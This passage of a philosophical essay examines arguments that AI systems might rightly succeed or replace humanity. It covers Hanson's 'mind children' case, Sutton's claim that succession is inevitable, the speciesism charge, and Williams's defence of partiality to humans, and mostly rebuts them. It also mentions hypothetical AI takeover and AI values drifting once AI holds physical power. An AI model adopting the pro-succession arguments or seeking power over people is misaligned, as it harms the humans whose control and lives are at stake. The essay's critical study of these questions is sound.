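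The essay replies that such beings would be too different from us to count as a continuation of us. Moravec imagines a bush-shaped robot with a trillion limbs that could break up into a cloud of tiny fliers. A lemur among our distant ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, and we probably have more in common with that lemur than such a robot would have with us. This difference is a good reason to doubt that we can tell whether the machines' world would be better than ours, but a weaker reason to deny that they would be our descendants, since we are descended from the lemur despite being so different from it.

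Hanson goes further than the people Torres describes, who want to become the machines themselves. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he argues that AI systems would be "literally our descendants" even if nobody's mind had been copied into them. He thinks our evolved fear of strange and powerful rivals is misplaced when we apply it to AI, because natural selection selects for creatures that favour their descendants, however odd those descendants look.

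Hanson's argument depends on an unusual definition of "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He says these parts were mostly DNA for billions of years, but in humans they have been mostly cultural for at least the last ten thousand. We are now building AI systems that tend to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music and law, because we want them to share our world. When those systems help to build better ones, they will tend to pass these features on, so AI systems will carry our "genes" in Hanson's sense.

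On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post about Hanson's essay, objects that he confuses genes with memes, the ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind. Humans carry many lines of inheritance, and what is good for one may be bad for another. Machines may well inherit our memes, but our DNA would die out. People who object to this are therefore not making an evolutionary mistake, because one lineage is competing with another. The post adds that, on Hanson's definition, the bacteria we excrete would count as our descendants.

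The same blog argues that culture is already gaining at the expense of DNA. Time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas can't also go into raising babies, and the blog considers this tradeoff the main cause of falling birth rates. If so, we can't assume that whatever carries on our culture also carries on our families.

Hanson could answer that genetic kinship matters less than his critic supposes. Adoptive parents pass on a language, a sense of humour and perhaps a religion, but no DNA, and their children are still theirs. That seems right, but adoptive parents also feed their children, care for them when they are ill and make promises to them. A professor whose lectures shape the behaviour of a thousand students doesn't become their parent. Cultural inheritance alone is too common to create the kind of bond that would make us want to leave someone our property.

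What natural selection favours can also differ from what people ought to do. A man could probably have far more descendants by donating sperm at every opportunity than by raising two children, but he does nothing wrong by choosing to raise two. Hanson's appeal to evolution may explain why we love our children, but it doesn't show that we should extend the same love to whatever meets his definition of a descendant.

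### Earth and space

In his best-known analogy, also in Quillette, Hanson imagines someone who argues that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth, because space is bigger, so people living there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks this argument is obviously mistaken. Before anyone lives in space, both groups are only possible descendants of ours, and evolution gives us no general reason to prefer one to the other, though it might make sense to take sides once both exist. He thinks the same is true of humans and AI systems, because AI systems would also be our descendants, spreading out into the space of possible minds.

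Hanson allows that some hostility to the settlers might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. This exception would apply to only some families, since anyone's grandchildren might emigrate. But if we count descent in the ordinary way, nobody's grandchildren will be AI systems, so in the case of AI the exception covers everyone. The analogy works only for someone who already accepts that cultural heirs are as good as biological ones.

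### Value drift

Hanson thinks value drift, the change of a society's values over generations, makes human successors nearly as alarming as artificial ones. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he starts by assuming that humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. He also assumes that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

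If Hanson is right, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours even without AI. They will be "unaligned", AI researchers' word for systems whose goals don't match what people want. If change came fifty times faster than today, a woman of thirty would live through 2,500 years' worth of it by the time she was eighty. Younger people would be more powerful than she was and would care about different things. He hopes older minds might be able to retire and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured.

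He then compares this future with the one that most frightens people, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. The AI's descendants would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, which he doubts matters much. The change would happen much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans.

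One reader of the blog pointed out that "all humans die" seems an important difference too. Hanson replies to this sort of worry that anyone who fears AI more must think human descendants are far less likely to kill their elders, and he asks how sure we are of that. We have some evidence about human descendants, because in every generation grown children have been stronger than their elderly parents, and most have looked after them or at least left them alone. This happened at ordinary rates of change, so it doesn't prove that people would behave as well if change were fifty times faster, but we have no comparable record for superhuman AI.

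The forecast of a fiftyfold acceleration is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's other writing. His Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that modern culture is drifting away from what helps societies survive, because norms change faster than they did centuries ago, there are fewer distinct cultures, and failing ones rarely die out. He sees falling birth rates as one result and expects a shrinking population to halt innovation after a bit over half a century's worth of further progress. Values could still drift in a stagnant world, but if cultural change tracks technology, as he says, we would no longer have a reason to expect it to speed up so much.

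Hanson regards AI as a possible remedy for cultural drift. People could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so without regulation the wages of those minds would soon fall to subsistence level. Digital cultures with bad norms could then succumb to poverty, disease and war, as human cultures did a few centuries ago, and the more adaptive ones would survive. He opposes strict control over digital minds, partly because he likens it to slavery and partly because it might stop them from developing their own cultures. He concludes that we should accept changes in their values that are roughly similar in style and degree to the changes human values would have gone through without digital minds. He adds that if digital minds might cure our cultural drift, that is a reason to prefer them.

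The remedy works because some of the digital minds live in cultures that fail, which is an odd thing to want for one's children. If those minds can suffer, their poverty is as bad as anyone else's. Hanson is concerned with whether civilisation keeps adapting. In an interview introduced by Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, he ranks the loss of our ability to evolve culturally as a greater danger than an AI takeover. In Faggella's interview, *Robin Hanson*, he warns that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present world order. Someone who cares mainly about how individuals fare might not want the more adaptive civilisation to win.

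### What Sutton predicts and what he recommends

In September 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Richard Sutton*, a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so we will reach superintelligence.
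4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the least secure, because the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Sutton could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be much wider than that between a physicist and a president. But he concludes only that power will pass either to AI or to humans enhanced by AI. If it passed to enhanced humans, people who kept their human bodies and families might still hold most of the world's power, so the four steps don't establish that machines will replace us.

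Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it, so Sutton needs further reasons for his optimism. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar prediction but is worried by it. In *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he told NDTV that humans will sooner or later cede control of civilisation to AI, and asked how anyone could keep power for ever over entities more powerful than themselves. He fears that this could mean the end of humanity, and describes people growing mentally feebler as they hand over more of their work.

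Sutton argues that building an intelligent machine would be a triumph for science and the humanities, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds. He also asks us to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designed mind could understand itself and design others. He thinks we should be proud of starting this change, and in his abstract he recommends that we embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a February 2026 talk called *The future of AI*, he was still presenting AI as the universe's inevitable next step.

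In June 2025, he predicted that superintelligent AI would be an "unalloyed good", according to *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025). He was less confident three months later, when he told Patel that succession could turn out well, less well or badly. If bad outcomes are possible, we need to know how to avoid them before we can feel proud of the result.

Sutton advises resisting central control. NUS News quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which he thinks would stifle the cooperation that produces everything good. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he said in Shanghai that September that AI and humans could both flourish through "decentralized cooperation", without a common purpose. He made a similar argument in a 2023 debate, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is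 the future of AI alignment?* Humans with different goals manage to live together, so he thought AI agents could have the same sort of autonomy without agreeing perfectly with us.

People do manage to live alongside others whose goals seem strange to them, but partly because no person is much more powerful than everyone else combined. If Sutton's fourth step is right, that condition would no longer hold.

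Sutton differs from Hanson on whether AI systems are our offspring. He told Patel that we can choose whether to call them our children and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He found it strange that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. But if it is a choice, kinship can give us a reason to accept AI successors only after we have decided to treat them as kin. Refusing to treat them as kin might be ungenerous, but it wouldn't be a factual mistake.

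### How children differ from AI systems

Sutton takes the comparison with children seriously. In an interview that IBM published in Japanese, he says we should think of AI systems as children rather than as tools or slaves. Parents guide and teach their children, who learn fairness and compassion from example and eventually become independent. He warns that if we treat AI systems as adversaries, they may end up with every reason to resist us.

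| | Human children | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents to their creation | Usually the parents; the child can't | Their developers; most other people have no say, and nor does the AI |
| Whose descendants they are | Two parents', and after many generations a large part of the population's | By DNA, nobody's; by culture, their designers' and those of anyone whose writing or example they learned from |
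| What they inherit | Genes, a human body and emotions, an upbringing, often property | Whatever their designers and training give them, which may include language, knowledge and some human values |
| How long the generations overlap | Decades, with the young helpless at first | Perhaps a person's whole life, while many generations of AI systems come and go |
| What happens to the old | They age and die anyway, often in their children's care | They could lose their work and influence in the prime of life |

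Parents would grow old and die at about the same age without children, and somebody has to take over what they leave behind. Humanity as a whole doesn't have a fixed lifespan, so it has no similar need for an artificial heir. AI systems would take over a world that human children could have inherited.

Parents also have little choice about what their children are like. They can't pick a baby's character at conception, and teenagers ignore much of what their parents tell them. By Sutton's own account, AI is different because people design it and can change it. Our ancestors didn't design our values because they didn't know how, not out of respect for us. A developer can't avoid influencing what an AI system values, even by letting it learn from experience, because somebody still has to choose the rewards.

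Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants. He advised people to concentrate on their own goals and families instead of the whole universe. But building a superintelligence affects other people's families more than asking for it to be safe does. Sutton is trying to build advanced AI himself. He left the company Keen in July 2026 to work on a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

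### Descendants we would not want

Patel objected that our descendants aren't necessarily fit to rule, even if we regard AI systems as part of humanity. The Nazis were human too, and if we knew that the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them.

Sutton answered Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He said that how we feel about change depends on how good we think the present is, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what was coming before supporting it.

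Patel's argument is stronger. People can prefer one outcome to another even when they can't control which one happens, just as a passenger can prefer a sober driver. A bad present is a reason to want something better, but the AI systems that take over might be worse.

Patel then suggested treating AI as good parents treat children. They try to make their son honest and unwilling to do harm, without planning for him to be president. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents still give their children a good education. By the end Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

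Requiring succession to be voluntary brings him much closer to his critics, because it means people must be able to refuse. But he also says succession is inevitable, in which case their refusal would make no difference. He can keep both claims only if he expects people to agree in the end, and his four steps give no reason to expect that.

### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined Hanson's argument in detail. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means treating it as an alien enemy because it is different. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, these people fear AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill people and seize property, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson denies both claims, so he sees the extra fear as mere favouritism towards our own group.

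Carlsmith agrees that we should be wary of this vice, since people have often mistaken harmless strangers for murderers. But he argues that some differences justify fear: if your neighbour enjoys killing people and you don't, you are right to worry when he gains power. He adds that the people most worried about AI generally don't mind that it is made of silicon, and are happy to care about the welfare of AI systems that can feel.

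Carlsmith also doubts that AI systems will turn out as human as Hanson expects. Hanson thinks they will resemble us because people will design them to fill human jobs, and that laws will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith replies that an AI trained to do a job well might not share the values of the people who used to do it, and that laws may not protect humans once AI systems hold most of the physical power. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarises a similar worry that even if we know how training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances. If that is true, we could train an AI to value friendship and law without knowing whether it would still value them once it no longer needed us.

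Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. If human values would drift until our descendants created a world we considered worthless, anyone who wants the future to be good would have a reason to control human descendants more, but no new reason to control AI less. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, an online discussion, contains a shorter version of this reply: earlier humans wouldn't have endorsed the drift of values among their human successors either.

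Hanson's supporters might point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this proves very little, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce people with other values. If we accidentally filled the future with creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they fully understood our reasons. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it is wrong and he came to agree, then by his own standards it would have been a mistake to stop later generations from abolishing it.

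This comparison separates progress from mere change. We can welcome descendants who disagree with us because they have understood something that we haven't. But Hanson thinks values changed mostly because of competition, chance and technology, with reason playing little part. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and we should be ready to accept a future that would horrify us in the same way. He needs to explain why that would be good.

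*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) recommends giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change through philosophical reflection, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such a handover would require a way to tell whether an AI had changed its mind for good reasons, so we wouldn't have to accept arbitrary changes in its values. But we often can't tell this about one another.

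Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about one generation deciding what all later ones will care about, whether they are humans or machines. But he points out that choosing which mind to create is different from brainwashing a mind that already exists. Say a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that would create Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. He notes that today's AI training is less innocent than diverting the boulder, because it reshapes a system that already exists.

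### Whether our ancestors' lack of control binds us

Faggella's interview *Richard Sutton* is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Ben Garfinkel, writing on an effective altruism forum, gives the best short defence of that idea, though he doesn't use it to argue for succession. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemics would follow. He thinks no generation really chooses the future as long as societies compete or drift.

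But Garfinkel separates whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome from whether the outcome will be worse. It could be much worse, because human biology biases people towards certain values and AI systems needn't share those biases. People can also lose control of their own lives without losing any control of history. He notes that the people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world, may have about as much influence over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over their own lives.

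It isn't unfair for us to have some control over our descendants just because our ancestors lacked control over theirs. They couldn't vaccinate their children, but it isn't unfair to them that we vaccinate ours. AI systems that nobody has built also have no claims that our control could override.

Sutton told Patel that we should avoid the feeling that "we are here first, we should always have it in a good way". His warning against entitlement has more force once AI systems with moral status exist, because arriving later would be a poor reason to give a sentient machine nothing. But people can object to replacement without relying on having come first. Like a tenant resisting eviction, they may object only because they live here now and have nowhere else to go.

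The charge of unfairness is strongest against a generation that tries to fix its values for ever. If every generation has an equal claim to shape the world it lives in, a generation that settles everything in advance takes more than its share. The same complaint applies to a generation that hands permanent power to AI, since its human children would have no say either.

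## The argument that favouring humans is speciesism

Someone who doesn't regard AI systems as our descendants may still think it is prejudiced to put humans ahead of them. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly said so to Elon Musk at a party in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk repeatedly asked why he was so sure that digital minds would not destroy what people value. More than once Page called him a "specieist", which Tegmark explains as someone who treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

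Accounts differ on the date. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places a quarrel of this kind at Musk's birthday party in 2013, so there may have been more than one. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, when he was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015. He testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. None of these accounts comes from Page.

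In Tegmark's account, Musk was asking whether digital life would be dangerous, and calling him a speciesist doesn't answer that. A farmer can fear wolves without thinking that their pain matters less than a sheep's. Page had also told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. But a machine that feels nothing and wants nothing has no interests to discount, so the charge of speciesism depends on the question Page dismissed.

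### Equal consideration of interests

The philosophy behind the charge comes mainly from Peter Singer. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he argues that we should give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone our actions affect. The same pain counts equally whether a person or a pig feels it. Equal consideration doesn't always mean equal treatment. Singer imagines having two doses of morphine after an earthquake and finding two victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. He argues that you should give both doses to the person in agony, because even the second will relieve more pain than it would for the other victim.

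Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) report in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that the philosopher Jeff Sebo takes seriously the view that beings with equal interests matter equally, whether they are made of carbon or silicon and whether they live now or in the distant future.

If an AI system could feel pain, equal consideration would forbid us to ignore its pain. But the principle wouldn't require us to let the system replace us, because our interests count too, and an interest in staying alive is among the strongest. If ten people and ten AI systems all wanted equally strongly to go on living, equal consideration would give no reason to prefer the AI systems.

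An argument for replacement therefore needs further assumptions. One is that AI systems would have stronger interests than ours or would outnumber us. Another is that we may add up the interests of separate individuals and choose the outcome with the larger total. Sebo takes this second assumption seriously as well, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list it separately from equal consideration. They also point out that several views can each deserve to be taken seriously even if their combination does not. If nobody has built the AI systems yet, the argument must also assume that the interests of merely possible beings count.

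### Machines that resemble us

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, defend the moral standing of machines without relying on utilitarianism. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. There could be AI systems that don't differ from human beings in any relevant respect.

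So there could be AI systems that deserve about as much consideration as we do. Schwitzgebel and Garza have in mind "human-grade" AI, which could reason as generally as people and feel joy and suffering as they do. The second premise is only that such systems are possible, so it can be true even if no existing chatbot feels anything.

The argument leaves open which differences are relevant. A follower of Kant might choose rationality, and a utilitarian might choose the capacity for pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly, so what a being is made of matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. They imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains, but neither they nor their friends know it. If you discovered that your oldest friend was one of them, it would be cruel to start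 treating her as less than a person.

That seems right about the friend, but she shares our whole way of life, and many of the AI systems people expect to build would not. Some philosophers also reject the charge of speciesism. Bernard Williams defended a preference for our own species, while Shelly Kagan argued that most people really prefer persons, whatever their species.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also ask whether people may dispose of what they have created. Suppose you build a human-grade robot that costs $10 a month to maintain, and after a couple of years you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. You could tell the robot to be grateful for the time it has had, since you would never have built it if you had expected to pay for ever. They compare you to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat, and who argue that he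 had eight happy years and that they would never have had him on other terms. That argument plainly doesn't justify killing the boy, and it doesn't justify disposing of the robot either. Schwitzgebel and Garza think we would owe such a robot more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence and character.

None of this gives machines a right to replace us, any more than one group of people has a right to replace another. If it would be wrong to switch off the robot for the sake of a happier one, by the same test it would be wrong to kill a person for the sake of a happier machine.

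This equality is harder to maintain if machines have much more to lose than we do. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a woman of eighty who can expect ten more years of life and has an artificial twin who can expect a thousand. Arguably the twin's death would be the greater tragedy. But if an AI system split into five copies and one died ten minutes later, that seems less tragic than an ordinary death. They warn that if morality were simply about maximising pleasure, we might have to destroy ourselves to make room for "a network of bliss machines". One way to avoid this is to give equal status to every being above a threshold of rationality, however clever it is.

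### Whether one life can make up for another

Some people defend eating humanely raised meat by saying that a happy steer would never have lived if nobody had wanted beef, and that another will soon take its place. Singer discusses this idea, which he calls replaceability, in *Practical Ethics*. On the total view, the new steer's life can make up for the old one's death. Singer contrasts this with the prior existence view, which counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On that view, the new steer's happiness does not compensate for the rest of the life the old steer loses.

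Both views have awkward consequences. On the prior existence view, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to have a child who would be miserable, since that child would exist only because of our choice. The total view may imply that people are as replaceable as steers. Singer tried to avoid this implication by giving special weight to beings who see themselves as existing over time. A woman who wants to finish her novel has a desire that death would frustrate, and creating another novelist wouldn't satisfy it. The same would be true of an AI system with plans of its own. But this protection depends on counting desires, and Singer later came to favour a utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and pain, which protects people less directly.

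Suppose that one scale can measure the well-being of both humans and AI systems, and that a human life contains 80 units and an AI system's life contains 90.

- **Killing:** someone could painlessly kill ten people who each have 80 units ahead of them, and use their resources to create ten AI systems.
- **No children:** ten people live out their lives in any case, and either ten human children or ten AI systems come after them.
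- **Rescue:** ten people and ten AI systems already exist, and there are only enough resources to keep one group alive.

| Case | Total view | Counting only those who exist anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Humans live: 800; AI systems replace them: 900 | Humans live: 800; AI systems replace them: 0 |
| No children | Human children: 1,600; AI systems: 1,700 | Human children: 800; AI systems: 800 |
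| Rescue | Humans survive: 800; AI systems survive: 900 | Humans survive: 800; AI systems survive: 900 |

On the total view, the outcome with the AI systems is better by 100 units in every case, whether ten people die or merely have no children. Most of us think there is an enormous difference between the two. A defender of the total view could reply that killing also causes fear and grief, which would make it worse overall if they came to more than 100 units. But then the killing would be wrong only because it upset other people, and it would be right if it were kept secret from them.

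If we count only people who will exist whatever we choose, the killing is clearly worse, because ten of them lose everything. This approach is neutral about having children, provided the living don't mind.

The rescue case is more troubling for humans. If we count only those who will exist anyway, AI systems that nobody has built don't count. Once they exist, they do, and their total of 900 is greater than the ten people's 800. A company that wanted to replace people could therefore build the machines first and appeal to their interests afterwards. Anyone who would still save the ten people needs another reason, such as a special tie to fellow humans or a limit on what we may do to individuals for the sake of a larger total.

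### Turning the charge round

If it is prejudiced to discount a machine's interests because it is made of silicon, it is equally prejudiced to discount a woman's interests because she is made of flesh. Someone who welcomed a digital future without caring whether anyone in it felt anything would be favouring silicon over people.

A consistent believer in the total view doesn't make this mistake. She counts every unit equally, and in her view the ten people lose only because their total is smaller. To be consistent, she should also be willing to switch off ten AI systems at 80 if ten humans at 90 could replace them, and to replace ten gloomy people with ten cheerful ones. Anyone who is appalled by replacing the gloomy people but happy for machines to replace humanity is applying a rule to humanity as a whole that they would never apply among humans.

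Shiller is less open to this complaint, because he rules out force and requires that people now living lose little. He does warn that our attachment to our own existence leads to biases in favour of our sex, race or species, and he asks readers to set them aside. But wanting to live, or to have children, doesn't imply that others matter less. A man who won't give up his house to a happier family may be selfish, but he isn't prejudiced against them if he would refuse anybody who asked.

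### Our treatment of animals

Humanity's treatment of other species suggests another reason to think that the world would be better off without us. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, a New York Times essay, the philosopher May (2018) lists three harms. Climate change is devastating ecosystems, our growing population is encroaching on others, and factory farms create many millions of animals who do little but suffer. He tentatively concludes that our extinction might make the world better and yet be a tragedy, because the world would lose art, science and other things that only humans can create. He later adds that we would have caused our own downfall, like Oedipus or King Lear (quoted in the blog Delight Springs, 2026).

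One might reply that our achievements justify our existence despite the suffering we cause. May asks how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and thinks that even one would be too many. His comparison works well against the view that human culture excuses factory farming. It is a weaker argument for extinction, because we can have that culture without factory farming.

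May isn't asking people now living to kill themselves, and he says that future humans are a very different case. But his argument assumes that we won't reform, since he writes that ending the wrong would probably require ending the species. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why we shouldn't stop destroying the world instead. Humanity did without factory farms for nearly all of its history, so we could presumably do without them again. Ending the damage to ecosystems will be harder with billions of people to feed, but a smaller or more careful population could do much less damage without going extinct.

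In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, which introduces his later book on the subject, May asks us to imagine learning that a child we were thinking of having was destined to cause irreparable harm. We don't know anything like that about our actual children. A typical child may well grow up to eat many factory-farmed chickens, but might also help to close the farms.

Even if we never reformed, our conduct would give claims only to those we had wronged. The animals we hurt may have a claim that we stop, and perhaps that we give back some of their habitat (whether a species as a whole can have a claim is a separate question). If a man starves his dogs, a court may take the dogs away, but it doesn't give his house to a stranger. Similarly, our treatment of animals doesn't give a claim to AI systems that we haven't harmed.

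The argument that AI systems should run the world because they would treat animals more kindly than we do is about results. It doesn't show that the systems are entitled to run it, and it would require evidence that they would be kinder. Our treatment of animals does give us reason to worry about how we would treat sentient machines, and either to protect them in law before we build them or not to build them.

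Concern about animal suffering doesn't always favour keeping animals alive. In the note where Shiller considers ending all animal life on Earth, he suggests it would be good to replace "the desperate and uncertain lives of wild animals" with artificial lives of optimal well-being. He admits that philosophers disagree about whether we have any duty to intervene in nature. May counts our spread into ecosystems as a harm, but if wild lives are as bad as Shiller suggests, the loss of those ecosystems might reduce suffering. This makes it hard to use both arguments against humanity at once. Shiller himself seems undecided, because in the body of his paper he says an artificial population could leave part of the Earth to return to its natural state.

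People could at least discuss their own replacement and agree to have no more children. Deer can't agree to anything, so somebody would have to kill or sterilise them, which for the deer would be hard to distinguish from extermination.

### How far humanity should step down

If animals and machines matter as much as some philosophers think, humanity might have to give up most of its priority even if it survived. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in their essay in the journal *Ethics* that three recent books come close to this conclusion and then retreat from it. The books are *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025), and *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025) by the anthropologist Webb Keane.

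The reviewers first consider insects. Suppose we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about ten billion billion insects, so together they would count for as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. AI could also threaten the priority we give humans. If beings who can consciously deliberate as well as we can deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems soon reach that level, we may have to share the world with a great many equals whose interests conflict with ours.

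Birch argues that we should take proportionate precautions to avoid causing suffering to any being with a realistic chance of being sentient. He includes all adult insects and would include some possible AI systems. Panels of ordinary citizens would decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers expect these panels to protect human interests whatever the principle implies. No such panel would vote to demolish London to prevent the deaths of the insects and other animals that die there each year. But if each species had seats on the panel in proportion to its numbers and its likely sentience, insects would have about a hundred seats for every human seat, even if there were only a 10% chance that they felt anything.

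Sebo thinks that in the distant future we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans and to live mainly in their service. For now, he recommends policies that help everyone, such as ending factory farming and developing AI cautiously. He also thinks we may put ourselves first to some extent, partly because of our bonds with one another and partly because we must look after ourselves to help others.

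The reviewers wish he had described the world he has in mind. They suggest it might be one where people work as janitors on a planet covered with server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. There, AI would have replaced humanity as the main holder of resources, although people would still be alive. The reviewers also find his advice for the present too mild. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they say, his advice is like telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

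Keane is more interested in how different cultures treat animals, gods and machines, and he thinks people may come to revere AI as they have revered gods. The reviewers point out that this could lead people to put AI's interests above their own, and that people have often chosen badly what to worship. They also object that a way of life can suit those who follow it and still be terrible for others, so we need to ask whether a cow or a machine can feel anything.

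Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong claim only that humanity deserves far less priority than it now gets if certain common moral principles are correct. They don't call for humanity's demotion themselves. One of them is tempted to accept the conclusion, while the other would rather reject or qualify the principles.

The most serious challenge in their essay is that if we put a person before an ant because people have richer minds, then an AI with a much richer mind might deserve to come before us. The reviewers think it suspiciously self-serving to suppose that humans are just above the highest threshold that matters. But we already use such a threshold among ourselves. A brilliant physicist doesn't have a higher moral status than her gardener, and it isn't self-serving of her to say so. By the same rule, a machine far cleverer than the physicist would have the same status as the gardener.

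## The case for partiality to humanity

If machines had the same moral status as humans, that status would give us no reason to save ten gardeners before ten machines. Most people would still save the gardeners. Many would also want the future to be human even if machines would make better use of it. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving extra weight to those with whom we have a special relationship. A mother can feed her son before a stranger's child because he is hers, without thinking that he is worth more than other children.

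Partiality to humanity can be defended as a preference, a permission or a duty. Someone might merely prefer a human future, as she might prefer her home town, and accept the result if others outvoted her. She might instead claim that she is permitted to refuse to make way for machines, even if the world would be better if she agreed. Or she might think that everyone has a duty to resist, so that anyone who helped the machines take over would be betraying the rest of us.

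### Important to whom

The best-known defence is "The Human Prejudice", an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, published after his death in 2003. Williams rejects the claim, often made by religious and humanist thinkers, that humanity matters in the grand scheme of things. As Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) explain in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, he denies that there is a "cosmic point of view" from which things could matter absolutely. On his view, humans are therefore neither more nor less important than other creatures in any absolute sense. But human beings are important to one another, and Williams thinks this is enough to justify their special concern for each other.

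He thought critics of speciesism had missed this. University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes his description of a lecture on the subject, in which he traced their mistake to trying to project human attitudes onto the universe. Sutton's advice to take the universe's point of view, and to be proud of starting its next stage, would be a clear example of this.

Williams also imagines benevolent visitors from space who run more peaceful societies than ours and propose to take charge of us. We could debate whether they would govern better, but he thinks we would also face a simpler question: "Which side are you on?" *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, quotes this question and applies it to malevolent aliens who attack Earth. The answer is easy in that case, but harder when the visitors mean well and may be right, which is closer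 to the debate about AI.

On this argument, we may side with humanity without first proving that humanity deserves it, but it is less clear whether we have a duty to. If there is no outside standpoint from which to condemn loyal humans, there is also none from which to condemn a woman who joins the visitors. Her neighbours could call her a traitor, but she might reply that she never agreed to put her species first.

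Someone who favours replacement doesn't need the cosmic point of view either. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that when people decide that humans are no more important than other creatures, they too are judging from a human point of view. A human being can care about happiness wherever it occurs, and many do. Williams gives us good reason to stop asking what matters from a cosmic point of view, but people still have to argue about what to care about.

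### Humans or persons

Williams supports his view with an example. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send as much help as we can without asking anything else about them. Pugh and his co-authors think the example works only because we assume the people inside can think and feel. If we heard they were all permanently unconscious, we would feel much less need to send every fire engine.

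Pugh and colleagues imagine that we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kind, intelligent alien, but not both. They think we must save the alien. If the human is conscious and as capable as the alien, they find it plausible that we may choose the human. On this view, we should care about others mostly because they are persons, meaning beings who can reason and are aware of themselves, and slightly more if they are also human.

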